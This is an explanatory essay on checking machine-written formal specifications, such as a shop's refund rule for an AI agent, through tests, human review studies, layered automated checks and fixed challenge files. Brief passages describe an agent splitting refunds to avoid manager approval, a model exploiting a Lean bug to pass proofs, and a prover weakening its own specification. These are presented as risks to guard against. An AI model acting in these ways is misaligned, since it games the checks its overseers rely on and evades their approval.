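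In a comparison of the work left for the user, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer histories on average than an older tool that separates candidates in pairs, and up to 10.83 times fewer. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it needed 2.52 times fewer. The most histories that any requirement needed was 11 with ARTEMIS and 93 with the older tool.

The users in this comparison were simulated and never made a mistake. A person who answers each question with 90% accuracy would get 11 in a row right only 31% of the time. Asking fewer questions therefore also lowers the risk of discarding the right specification.

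### Tests written by a model

Users may not have time to think of good tests, so a model could write the tests too. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, reports that the tool's first proposed test was correct for 61% of problems in one collection and 73% in another. Newer models do better, at least on a different kind of task.

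Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, used GPT-5 to write tests for 43 requirements in Alloy, a language for describing how the things in a system may be related. Half the tests were situations the requirement should allow, and half were situations it should forbid. When the prompt included several examples of Alloy tests, 96% of the tests were valid. Without examples, the share fell to 46%, mainly because of mistakes in Alloy's syntax.

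The researchers then ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written over the years. The figures are averages over the requirements for which all of GPT-5's tests were valid.

| Tests for each requirement | Wrong specifications that passed |
|---|---|
| 1 to allow, 1 to forbid | 38.1% |
| 2 to allow, 2 to forbid | 17.0% |
| 3 to allow, 3 to forbid | 9.9% |
| 4 to allow, 4 to forbid | 7.5% |
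| 5 to allow, 5 to forbid | 6.4% |

Even ten tests caught every wrong specification for only five of the 35 requirements in the last row. One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. The most common mistake was to specify that no professor is enrolled, because the students writing the specifications assumed that nobody could be both a professor and a student. This wrong version passes a test with an enrolled student and another with an enrolled professor who isn't a student. A test with an enrolled professor who is also a student would reveal the mistake, but a test writer who makes the same assumption won't think of it.

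GPT-5 sometimes made the same mistakes as the students. One requirement was "A professor cannot teach colleagues". In the reference specification, colleagues are professors who teach a course together, but many students took the word to mean any other professor. GPT-5 did the same in all three runs of the experiment. Nine of its 14 tests that contradicted the reference were for this requirement.

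The table probably understates this problem. It leaves out any requirement with an invalid test, and a requirement the model misreads is likely to have one. Outside a benchmark there is no reference specification, so nobody would know which requirements to leave out.

If the same model writes both a rule and its tests, the rule can pass because both contain the same misreading. A model that misreads "refunds over $100" as meaning single refunds might well write a test with two $60 refunds, but it would mark the second one "allow", so the shop's rule would pass. The model can still suggest the situation if the owner decides the verdict without seeing the model's.

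### Repairing a rule until its tests pass

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a formal version of a company's policy. In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that repairs these formal policies with the help of tests.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a parental leave policy. A chatbot tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify. The expected result in the company's test is "invalid", but the checker returns "valid" because the policy grants leave after six months and has no rule excluding part-time staff. The software proposes a change to the rules, runs all the saved tests on it, and tries again if any still fail. The user then sees the changed rules,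 with each test's result before and after, and accepts or rejects the change.

The service also uses a form of distinguishing example. When different translations of a chatbot's answer would lead to different verdicts, it shows scenarios in which the translations diverge.

A rule repaired to pass a fixed set of tests can pass them for the wrong reason. Suppose the shop adds the second $60 refund as a test, with the verdict "block". A rule that blocks any unapproved second refund on an order would pass, but it would also stop a customer from returning two $20 shirts a week apart. AWS tells users they can accept a change "with confidence" if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. Keeping some tests out of the repair process and running them only at the end would be safer.

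AWS also recommends checking the repaired policy's coverage and accuracy against its source document, but that won't reveal anything the document leaves out. Extra tests from the same source may not help either. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) introduced tests that the service generates from the policy document, so the service is unlikely to test split refunds if the document never mentions them.

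### When no candidate is right

Questions can only help the user choose among the candidates a model has produced. In one of TiCoder's simulations, with an older version of GPT-4, the top-ranked program was correct for 67% of problems before any questions, 82% after one and 84% after five. More questions could have raised this to at most about 87%, because for the other 13% of problems none of the model's 100 programs was correct.

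Similarly, ARTEMIS found no plausible specification for 31 of the 218 requirements (14%) in up to 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the experts' specifications to the candidates before counting the questions, so the reported savings depend on a right answer always being available.

Sometimes the user's answers eventually contradict every candidate, which shows that the right reading is missing. But the answers can also select a wrong rule without any contradiction. Suppose the owner wants to limit the total a customer gets back in a month, which none of the twelve candidates does. The owner blocks the second $60 refund on the same order, since both fall in one month. Only the candidates that count by order remain, and two more answers select one of them. That rule will let the agent refund $60 on each of five orders in a month without approval, and the owner has no reason to suspect that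 it is wrong.

A question about two orders a week apart would have exposed the mistake, but the software never shows it because all the remaining candidates allow both refunds. So it helps to show the owner a few more cases after the choice, including some where every candidate gives the same result. The owner should also be able to answer "it depends" and explain why, since the explanation may contain the missing reading.

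### What a run of passed tests proves

Random cases can find faults that comparing candidate readings would miss. The shop could draw past refund requests at random, work out the outcome of each under the new rule, and ask the owner whether that outcome is right.

If the owner disagrees with the rule on a share p of all cases, the chance that n random cases include no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the owner agrees with the rule on all n cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the owner would disagree with it on no more than about 3/n of all such cases. With 60 cases the limit is 5%, and with 300 it is 1%.

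A limit of 1% may not be reassuring if the remaining cases are expensive. If one refund request in a thousand involves a split refund, a random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of including no split refunds, while a single distinguishing example tests that case directly. The sample must also show each order's earlier refunds, or the owner will see an ordinary $60 payment and approve it.

The 3/n limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. It doesn't cover GPT-5's Alloy tests, because the model chose them instead of drawing them at random. It also stops applying if behaviour changes after the rule comes into force. The shop's past requests might come from a time when human staff paid each refund in one go. If an agent finds it can avoid waiting for a manager by splitting payments, it could make a one-in-a-thousand case common within a week. The shop would then need a new sample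 from the agent's refunds.

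## Asking people to review the specification

After all these checks, somebody usually reads the specification and approves it. The approval is useful only if that person would have rejected a wrong specification. Suppose one rule in ten is wrong. If a reviewer approves 90% of the right rules and 90% of the wrong ones, 10% of the approved rules are still wrong. If the reviewer instead approves 95% of the right rules but only 40% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 4.5%. Researchers have tested how well people tell right specifications and plans from wrong ones, and some participants approved wrong ones almost as often as right ones.

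### Two experiments with a game

Many robotics researchers assume that people can read a formal specification and tell whether it will produce the behaviour they want. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors. The three then ran a test themselves.

In one study, 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, checked rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to bring a flag home without running into the red team, whose pieces never move. Each rule restricts the moves blue may plan and is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic with time limits and numerical values. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the rule wins the game.

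Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because blue could follow it and still lose. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Half the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%. Participants averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people.

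Participants also tended to make the more dangerous mistake of accepting bad rules. They were right more often than wrong on valid rules, but wrong more often than right on rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding a winning plan doesn't prove that a rule is valid, because a rule is invalid if it allows even one losing plan.

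Each rule appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. A phrase-by-phrase translation into English removes the unfamiliar symbols, but the reader still has to work out everything the rule allows.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the others. But they were about as confident when wrong as when right, so an expert's confidence is weak evidence that they have read a rule correctly.

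*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether active learning (here, working through examples) would help. In a similar game, blue had 30 steps to reach a goal while keeping its distance from red. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

Two of the three groups had to draw routes before they answered. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three routes that satisfied it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one route that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked that each route satisfied the rule.

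| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draws routes | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draws routes, with feedback from software | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, the average someone would get by knowing the answer to 30% of the questions and tossing a coin for the rest. The scores leave out eight people who gave up. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken.

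The exercise may have failed because a rule can allow thousands of winning routes and only a few losing ones, so drawing three winning routes is little evidence that the rule is valid. People who wrongly approved an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than people who rejected it. Those who approved it understood the rule well enough to follow it but didn't see how it could fail.

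One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If even that robot couldn't run into red, the participant only had to check whether it could reach the goal in time. The shop's owner could similarly imagine an agent trying to pay out as much money as possible without asking a manager, which would soon lead it to split a refund.

In this second experiment, people were not significantly worse at judging invalid rules than valid ones, so affirmation bias may depend on the task. Both games were also new to the participants, and the games' rules were much longer than the shop's. Most people would probably read `amount ≤ 100 or approved(order)` correctly, but the owner would have difficulty noticing what the rule leaves out.

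### Where trained readers go wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some temporal logic, noticed. Two of the study's researchers were there and wondered how common such mistakes were. The team then tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered temporal logic before.

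| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Some of the writing errors came from the English. Eighteen of the formulas from the 2021 students fitted another reasonable reading of the sentence. But most errors fell into a few types, which the researchers put into a catalogue:

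- People take "x until y" to be true even if y never happens. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 made this mistake when reading formulas. They would misread ¬refund U approved, the earlier formula for "no refunds until a manager approves".
- People leave out "always". This was the most common error in writing. Without G, a rule that every refund needs a receipt applies only to the first moment.
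- People assume that "x until y" requires x to stop when y starts.
- People apply the second half of an "if" to the next step instead of the current one.
- People assume that nothing changes unless the formula mentions it.

A reviewer who shares one of these misconceptions with a formula's writer will approve the resulting mistake. The researchers did better than the students but still misread about one short formula in seven.

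Even experts who understand the notation can disagree. In the study of Lean translations by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science scored the same statements without seeing the judge models' grades. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of the statements. The lower figure is not far above what chance could produce, because two people who each independently labelled a random 80% of statements faithful would agree on about 68% of them.

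One reviewer judged 36 of 58 translations faithful, while another judged 51 of 59 faithful in the same set. On a different set, the first reviewer was the most lenient of the three, so a team could not correct for the difference by assuming that the first reviewer is always stricter.

One dispute among the reviewers was about a map between two groups. The textbook states that the map preserves multiplication. The Lean translation doesn't state this, but the type of object it uses guarantees it. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it because they disagreed about what counts as stating a property. More mathematical training wouldn't settle that disagreement, but a team can settle it by agreeing on a policy before the review starts.

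### Showing what a rule allows

People do much better at reviewing a rule when software works out its consequences for them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes PolicySummarizer, a tool that does this for cloud access policies, which can be hard to follow even when they are short.

In one example, a musician wants to make some songs public. The policy allows everyone to read every file, then denies access to every file not on a list of exceptions. The reader has to combine a permission, a prohibition and a "not" to find out which files are public.

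PolicySummarizer does this in four steps:

1. It converts the policy into an automaton, a network of states that accepts exactly the file names the policy allows.
2. It turns the automaton into a text pattern, which is exact but often long.
3. A language model writes a simpler pattern.
4. A program measures how far the two patterns overlap, by counting the names they match up to a certain length. If the overlap is too small, the user sees the exact pattern instead.

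The musician gets a pattern for MP3 files in one folder and text files in another. The fourth step is necessary because the model sometimes fails badly. For 27 of 546 Amazon policies, its simpler pattern had almost nothing in common with the exact one.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool with 41 software engineers and graduate students. In one task, participants had to find everything a policy allowed when it contained one broad permission and several narrow ones. In the other, they had to compare two versions of a policy and list the files that had become accessible and those that no longer were.

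| Task | Policy code | PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Name an allowed file outside the expected folder | 71% | 85% |
| List newly accessible files | 44% | 95% |
| List files no longer accessible | 39% | 93% |

The right answer to both of the last two questions was "none", because the second version stated the same policy in different words. Most people working from the code alone reported changes that hadn't happened. This error is the opposite of affirmation bias. People who don't clearly understand what a policy does can raise false alarms as well as miss real faults.

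Everyone worked with the code first and the tool second, so practice could explain part of the improvement. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues assumed that practice caused the whole gain on the second task, where half of the people who had been wrong corrected themselves. At that rate of correction, 28 or 29 of the 41 participants would have reached the right answer on the hardest task, but 38 did.

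The bigger limitation is that participants did not have to decide whether a policy was the one they wanted. They answered questions about what the policy allowed, and the tool displayed the answers. The 93% therefore measures how well they understood the policy, not how many wrong policies they would have rejected.

It helps reviewers a lot when software works out what a specification allows, because they can then concentrate on comparing that with what the user wants. Software can do the first job exactly, but only a person who knows the intent can do the second. Someone who reads a formula has to do both at once, and may be too busy working out what it allows to think about whether it matches the intent.

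Greenman and colleagues' results also suggest that concrete cases are easier than formulas. They showed people a formula and a sequence of events and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. In the 2021 class, 64 of 513 answers (12%) contained an identifiable misconception, compared with error rates of 23% for reading formulas and 47% for writing them. Part of the difference is luck, since people can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly. The programmers who tested TiCoder also judged programs more accurately after considering a few test cases.

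What reviewers catch depends on which consequences they see. An owner could read a complete description of what the shop's rule allows and still not think of split refunds. Hurley and colleagues recommend that software look for such edge cases and show them to reviewers, though they didn't test this.

A solver should compute the outcomes, because language models are unreliable at it. Vatsa and colleagues gave several reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The models predicted the result correctly for only 59% to 68% of the requests. Newer models may do better, but they would still be predicting a result that a solver can compute.

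### More readers and different readers

For decades, software engineers have used group reviews, called inspections, to find faults in written requirements. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) report universal agreement that inspections are effective, but consider it uncertain whether they are worth their cost.

How well an inspection works depends partly on how people read the document. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) divided 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three, and each team inspected two requirements documents. Some students read without a method, and others used a checklist. In a third approach, each team member followed a different "scenario", a systematic procedure for finding one class of fault. The researchers expected the scenarios to work best, and their results suggest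 that the choice of method significantly affected performance.

Another approach is N-fold inspection, in which N teams inspect the same document independently and then combine their findings. Martin and Tsai (1990) tried this in a pilot study, reported in *N-Fold Inspection*, and concluded that it was a cost-effective way to find faults and might suit critical software.

In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992) had nine teams inspect a document in which the researchers had planted a known number of faults. An ordinary inspection records only the faults that somebody found. Because the researchers knew how many faults they had planted, they could calculate the share that one team found, or that all nine found together.

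If each team finds a share p of the faults, and chance alone decides which ones, N teams together find a share 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one third, three teams find 70% of the faults and nine find 97%. But there may be some faults that no team can recognise. If these make up a quarter of the total, and each team still finds a third of all the faults, three teams find about 62% and nine find about 75%, so further teams would add almost nothing.

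Nobody can see the shop's problem from the request alone, so adding one reviewer who knows the business helps more here than adding several engineers.

Basili, Green and colleagues built this variety into a method called perspective-based reading. One reviewer reads the requirements as a tester would, another as a developer and another as a user, on the assumption that together they cover more. The students who looked for ambiguities in the health-records rules provide some support for that assumption, since those who leaned towards policy noticed different kinds of ambiguity from those who leaned towards technology.

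### Approving an agent's plan

A plan for an AI agent is easier to read than a formula, but people can still miss its flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and half of them could edit it first.

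| Plans | Participants who trusted the plan |
|---|---|
| Three correct plans | 75–97% |
| Three flawed plans | 73–97% |

The ranges cover the three tasks and four versions of the experiment. They are almost identical, so a participant's approval was almost no evidence that a plan was right.

This is slightly unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted trusting any flawed plan as a mistake. The assistant carried out the flawed plan for the credit card bill correctly about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The currency task is a clearer test. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. In the groups that couldn't edit the plan, it failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of participants trusted it.

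Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct. On an alarm-setting task, the success rate fell from 89–95% with the original plan to 75–82% when people could change it. A specification corrected by a reviewer therefore needs the same checks as the original.

### Approving by habit

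Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats that figure as evidence that human oversight isn't working as intended.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Someone has to show reviewers a command they ought to refuse to find out whether they are paying attention.

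Anthropic ran sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each one, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

Suppose a specification reviewer were equally inattentive, catching 13.6% of wrong rules and approving every correct one. If one rule in ten were wrong before the review, 8.8% of the approved rules would still be wrong.

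An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers stopped six. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had nothing to lose in the artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful than usual.

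Frequent requests also push people to write rules that are too loose. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command. These permissions are specifications too, and users may have written them mainly to stop the requests.

People seem more willing to object to a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some rejections will be matters of taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were flawed, so the figure doesn't contradict He and colleagues. But it suggests that people respond differently to one substantial question than to a long series of small ones.

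Experience may change where people put their attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. Interrupting works only if the problem is visible, and a $60 refund looks normal.

An owner reviewing one refund rule is much like someone reading a plan, but an owner who has to approve all 88 rules of a medical policy in one afternoon will probably be approving them without careful reading by the end.

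### A procedure for the shop

No experiment has tested a complete review procedure for machine-written rules, but the evidence supports one along these lines:

1. Choose three readers who know different things. The owner knows what the shop wants, an engineer can read the formula, and someone who deals with fraud can look for ways to get money out without breaking the rule. They work separately and compare notes afterwards, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the others.
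2. Show the owner concrete cases before the rule. The owner decides whether the agent should pay, and only then sees what the rule would do. The first cases should be those on which the candidates differ, such as the second $60 refund.
3. Show the owner the rule in explicit English, and ask a question that requires an answer: "What is the most the agent could refund on one order without a manager?" Under the shop's rule there is no limit. An owner who writes "$100" has misunderstood the rule, and one who writes "no limit" will probably want to change it.
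4. Keep the batches small. Nobody has measured the best size for rules, but attention in the Anthropic study was very low after 50 requests, so ten rules at a time is a cautious choice. If there are too many rules, the readers should start with those that could cost money or do harm.
5. Mix in some rules with planted errors, and count how many the readers find.

The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that translators make, such as a missing condition, a limit on each payment instead of the total, or an amount in cents instead of dollars. A rule with its meaning reversed is too easy to notice. Most errors should make the rule too loose, since customers will report many of the rules that are too strict. The enforced rules must come from a separate, clean copy, so that a planted error can never reach the gateway.

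Suppose the shop plants ten errors and the readers find six of them, along with three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are probably about five real errors, and two are still in the rules. This estimate is rough because only ten errors were planted. The true detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so there could be between three and twelve real errors. Even readers who found all ten planted errors might miss up to a quarter of such errors. Adding up the results of several reviews would give a better estimate, as long as the readers and the kinds of error stay much the same.

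The shop should also include a few rules that it has already confirmed, to measure how often readers reject a good one. Otherwise a reader could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Readers should know in advance that some rules are wrong, because this gives them a reason to check each one. If they miss most of the planted errors, their approval of that batch shouldn't count, and other people should review it.

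Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. If nobody at the shop has considered split refunds, nobody will plant a rule that allows them, and the readers could find every planted error and still approve the rule that lost $120.

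## Combining the checks, approving the result and revising it

Every check described so far lets some wrong specifications through, so a team will usually combine several before enforcing a specification. It then needs to estimate how many errors remain after the last check.

### What is left after a check and a review

The best figures for such an estimate come from NGAC-IR, the system that translates access rules and restates them in English. Of its 714 translated sentences, 31 had real errors. Habib and colleagues' automatic check sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors.

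If a check flags a share f of E errors, and reviewers recognise a share d of the flagged ones, E(1 − fd) errors remain. Here f is 26/31, or 84%. Habib and colleagues didn't measure d, so for illustration the table borrows two values from groups who weren't reading access rules. One is 65%, the average accuracy of people who judged rules for a grid game. The other is 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command.

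| Procedure | Sentences people read | Errors left | Share of the 714 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check and no review | 0 | 31 | 4.3% |
| Check, then perfect reviewers | 75 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Check, then reviewers who recognise 65% | 75 | 14 | 2.0% |
| Check, then reviewers who recognise 13.6% | 75 | 27 | 3.8% |
| No check, reviewers who recognise 65% | 714 | 11 | 1.5% |

With reviewers at 65%, the check flagged nine of the 14 remaining errors, but a person then approved them. A perfect check would remove about three of the 14 errors, and perfect reviewers would remove nine.

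Reading all 714 sentences seems to work better than using the check, but only if people stay alert for nearly ten times as long. If their detection rate drops from 65% to below about 55%, the check works better. Such a drop is plausible, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused far less often late in a session.

The table also assumes that reviewers never make a correct rule wrong. Of the 75 flagged sentences, 25 were correct. If reviewers made one in ten of those wrong, they would add two or three errors.

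### Why miss rates don't multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks gives their combined miss rate only if the checks miss errors independently. Otherwise the result can be far off. Habib and colleagues ran their check with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge model, then again with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. The check missed five of the 31 errors with Qwen and seven with gpt-oss. If the misses were independent, we would expect about one error to be missed in both runs (31 × 5/31 × 7/31 = 1.1), but four were.

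The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The check with gpt-oss missed 23% of all the errors but 80% of those that Qwen missed. A team considering an additional check needs to know how many of the errors missed by its existing check the new one would also miss, which it can measure by running the new check on those errors.

Part of the overlap arises because both runs included the same rule checks, which look for words such as "may" and "must". If those checks alone caught 17 errors, only 14 depended on the judges, and we would expect 2.5 shared misses if the judges erred independently. With so few errors, the difference between 2.5 and the four observed could be chance.

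Checks tend to fail together when they draw on the same information.

| Check | Information it uses | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver tests on the formula | The formula and the list of tools | A consistent rule that means the wrong thing |
| Repeated translations, judge models, round trips | The request | A misreading that comes naturally to models |
| Replay of old conversations | Records of past work | A rule that is too loose |
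| Distinguishing examples | The owner's verdicts | A reading that no candidate has |
| A fraud specialist's search for loopholes | Knowledge of how people cheat | A rule that is too strict |

A second judge model relies on the same request as the first, so it adds little. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also use repetition, formalizing a chatbot's statement several times and comparing the results. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* reports soundness above 99% for this method when judging statements against an existing formal policy. If that policy misstates the company's intent, every repetition uses the same wrong policy.

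A crude check can be more useful than a sophisticated one if it uses different information. One of the rule checks in NGAC-IR does little more than look for phrases such as "is presented with", which imply permission to see something, in sentences where the model recorded no permission. It flagged 11 sentences, ten of which had errors. The judge model had no rule to check in those sentences.

### Fixing the approved text

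Once someone has approved a specification, whoever searches for a proof, plan or program that satisfies it must not be able to change it. Otherwise, the easiest way to succeed may be to weaken the specification.

Lean users have worked out a procedure for this. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a post on the Lean community's forum, recommends "challenge files", in which a trusted person states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. A program called Comparator, which the organisation behind Lean maintains, compares the finished proof with that file. As Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe it, Comparator accepts a proof only under these conditions:

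- The theorem's statement is identical to the trusted copy.
- Every definition that the statement depends on is identical too.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms, which in their setup are Lean's standard three, so it can't simply assume the result.
- Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepts the whole proof again from scratch.

Comparator compiles the submission in a sealed-off environment, because a Lean file can run other code while it compiles. These precautions seem justified, since one reply to Rute describes proofs by a DeepSeek model that exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with a placeholder without warning.

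Comparator does not check whether the trusted statement is correct, and Rute warns that the statement may be wrong. Another participant, Timothy Chow, thinks this risk is easier to handle for a famous conjecture than for a minor lemma in a new paper, whose Lean version an ordinary referee would struggle to compare with the text. A company's refund rule is more like the lemma, since few people outside the company will examine it.

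The requirement about definitions matters for the shop too, because its order system defines `approved(order)`. If a developer changes that system so that "approved" also covers orders approved for shipping, the rule allows refunds that no manager has seen, even though its text is the same. The approval should therefore cover the definitions, units and tool descriptions as well as the rule, and the gateway could refuse to load the rule if any of them has changed.

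The text that people approve must also be the text that the software enforces. NGAC-IR records the condition on a permission, such as registration still being open, but NIST's Policy Machine, which enforces the finished policy, cannot check conditions. In the ordinary export, conditional permissions apply at all times, so 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) give more access than the policy states. The Policy Machine still gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, because Habib and colleagues had derived the expected answers from the compiled rules. For real use, they recommend a stricter export. It leaves out the conditional permissions, so the Policy Machine denies them, and lists them for the application to check.

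### The wrong version of Erdős problem 124

Mathematics has the clearest examples of a fixed, faithfully translated specification that still wasn't what people meant. Several come from the many problems Paul Erdős posed, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website.

In November 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem is about numbers written with only the digits 0 and 1 in a given base. In base 3, the first few are 1, 3, 4 and 9. If several different bases d₁, d₂, … are all at least 3, and the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1, can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of numbers of this kind, with at most one from each base? The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, and with them 20 can be written as 3 + 16 + 1.

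Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives two versions in Lean. Aristotle solved the one that allows every power of a base, including the zeroth power, which is 1. The version that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996 leaves out the smallest powers, so each number being added must end in at least one zero when written in its base. It also requires the bases to have no common factor, because if they were all even, every sum would be even. Having a 1 from every base makes the problem much easier. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

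The translation and the proof were both right. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirms that Erdős asked the easier question in two fairly obscure collections in 1997, and speculates that he may have meant the harder one. If so, the mismatch was between what Erdős meant and what he wrote. A reviewer who compared the Lean statement with the 1997 text would have approved it.

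Two reactions in the thread are useful to anyone who approves specifications. Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was correct before anyone celebrated. He also pointed out how short the proof was. Another participant rightly replied that an interesting theorem can have a short proof. An easy success therefore doesn't show that a specification is wrong, but it is a good reason to read the specification again.

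### Sixty-three correct answers, thirteen to the question meant

Google DeepMind ran the research agent Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians found 12 of these ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

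| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

A proof checker could have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but it would have accepted the 50 that correctly answered a different question. Those 50 make up 79% of the correct answers. The share of faulty statements among all 700 is probably lower, because a misreading often makes a problem trivial, and solvers succeed most often on trivial problems.

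Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one accepted definition. Bloom's site specifies which definitions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that information. Supplying a glossary with the request takes little effort and helps prevent such misreadings. A business can do the same for words such as "order" and "customer".

Other misreadings came from slips on the site or in Erdős's own papers. The error in Problem 75 was especially hard to catch because Aletheia's solution was not trivial, so it didn't look suspicious. The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. He had stated it correctly in two other papers, but the team discovered the error only by consulting outside experts. Comparing a request with other statements of the same wish by the same person might therefore catch errors that comparing it with the specification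 can't. For example, the shop's staff handbook might give the rule as "refunds totalling more than $100 on an order".

Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that the longest step was checking whether the answers were new and addressed the intended problem. It took more effort than checking whether they were correct.

### Choosing the question before the search

For Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom settled the statements before any model attempted them. Bloom chose the problems in August 2026 from those still open, and they became 68 conjectures in Lean. Volunteers and others had already formalized 50 for a Google DeepMind library. An automatic pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. If a problem was not well-posed, Bloom picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

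In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures with a budget of $300 per conjecture, and four other models solved none. People and AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page tracking the set. For Epoch's own runs, each statement existed before its proof, so readers can consult it to see exactly what was proved.

An earlier project shows why this helps. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine formal statements from seven problems, and consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. In two of the other three, the agent had settled some parts or only a variant.

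In the remaining one, problem 741, the answer to one part depends on what "density" means. As one counts further, the share of whole numbers that belong to a set may settle on a single value, called the exact density, or keep swinging between a higher value (the upper density) and a lower one (the lower density). The agent disproved this part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. It is still open for lower density.

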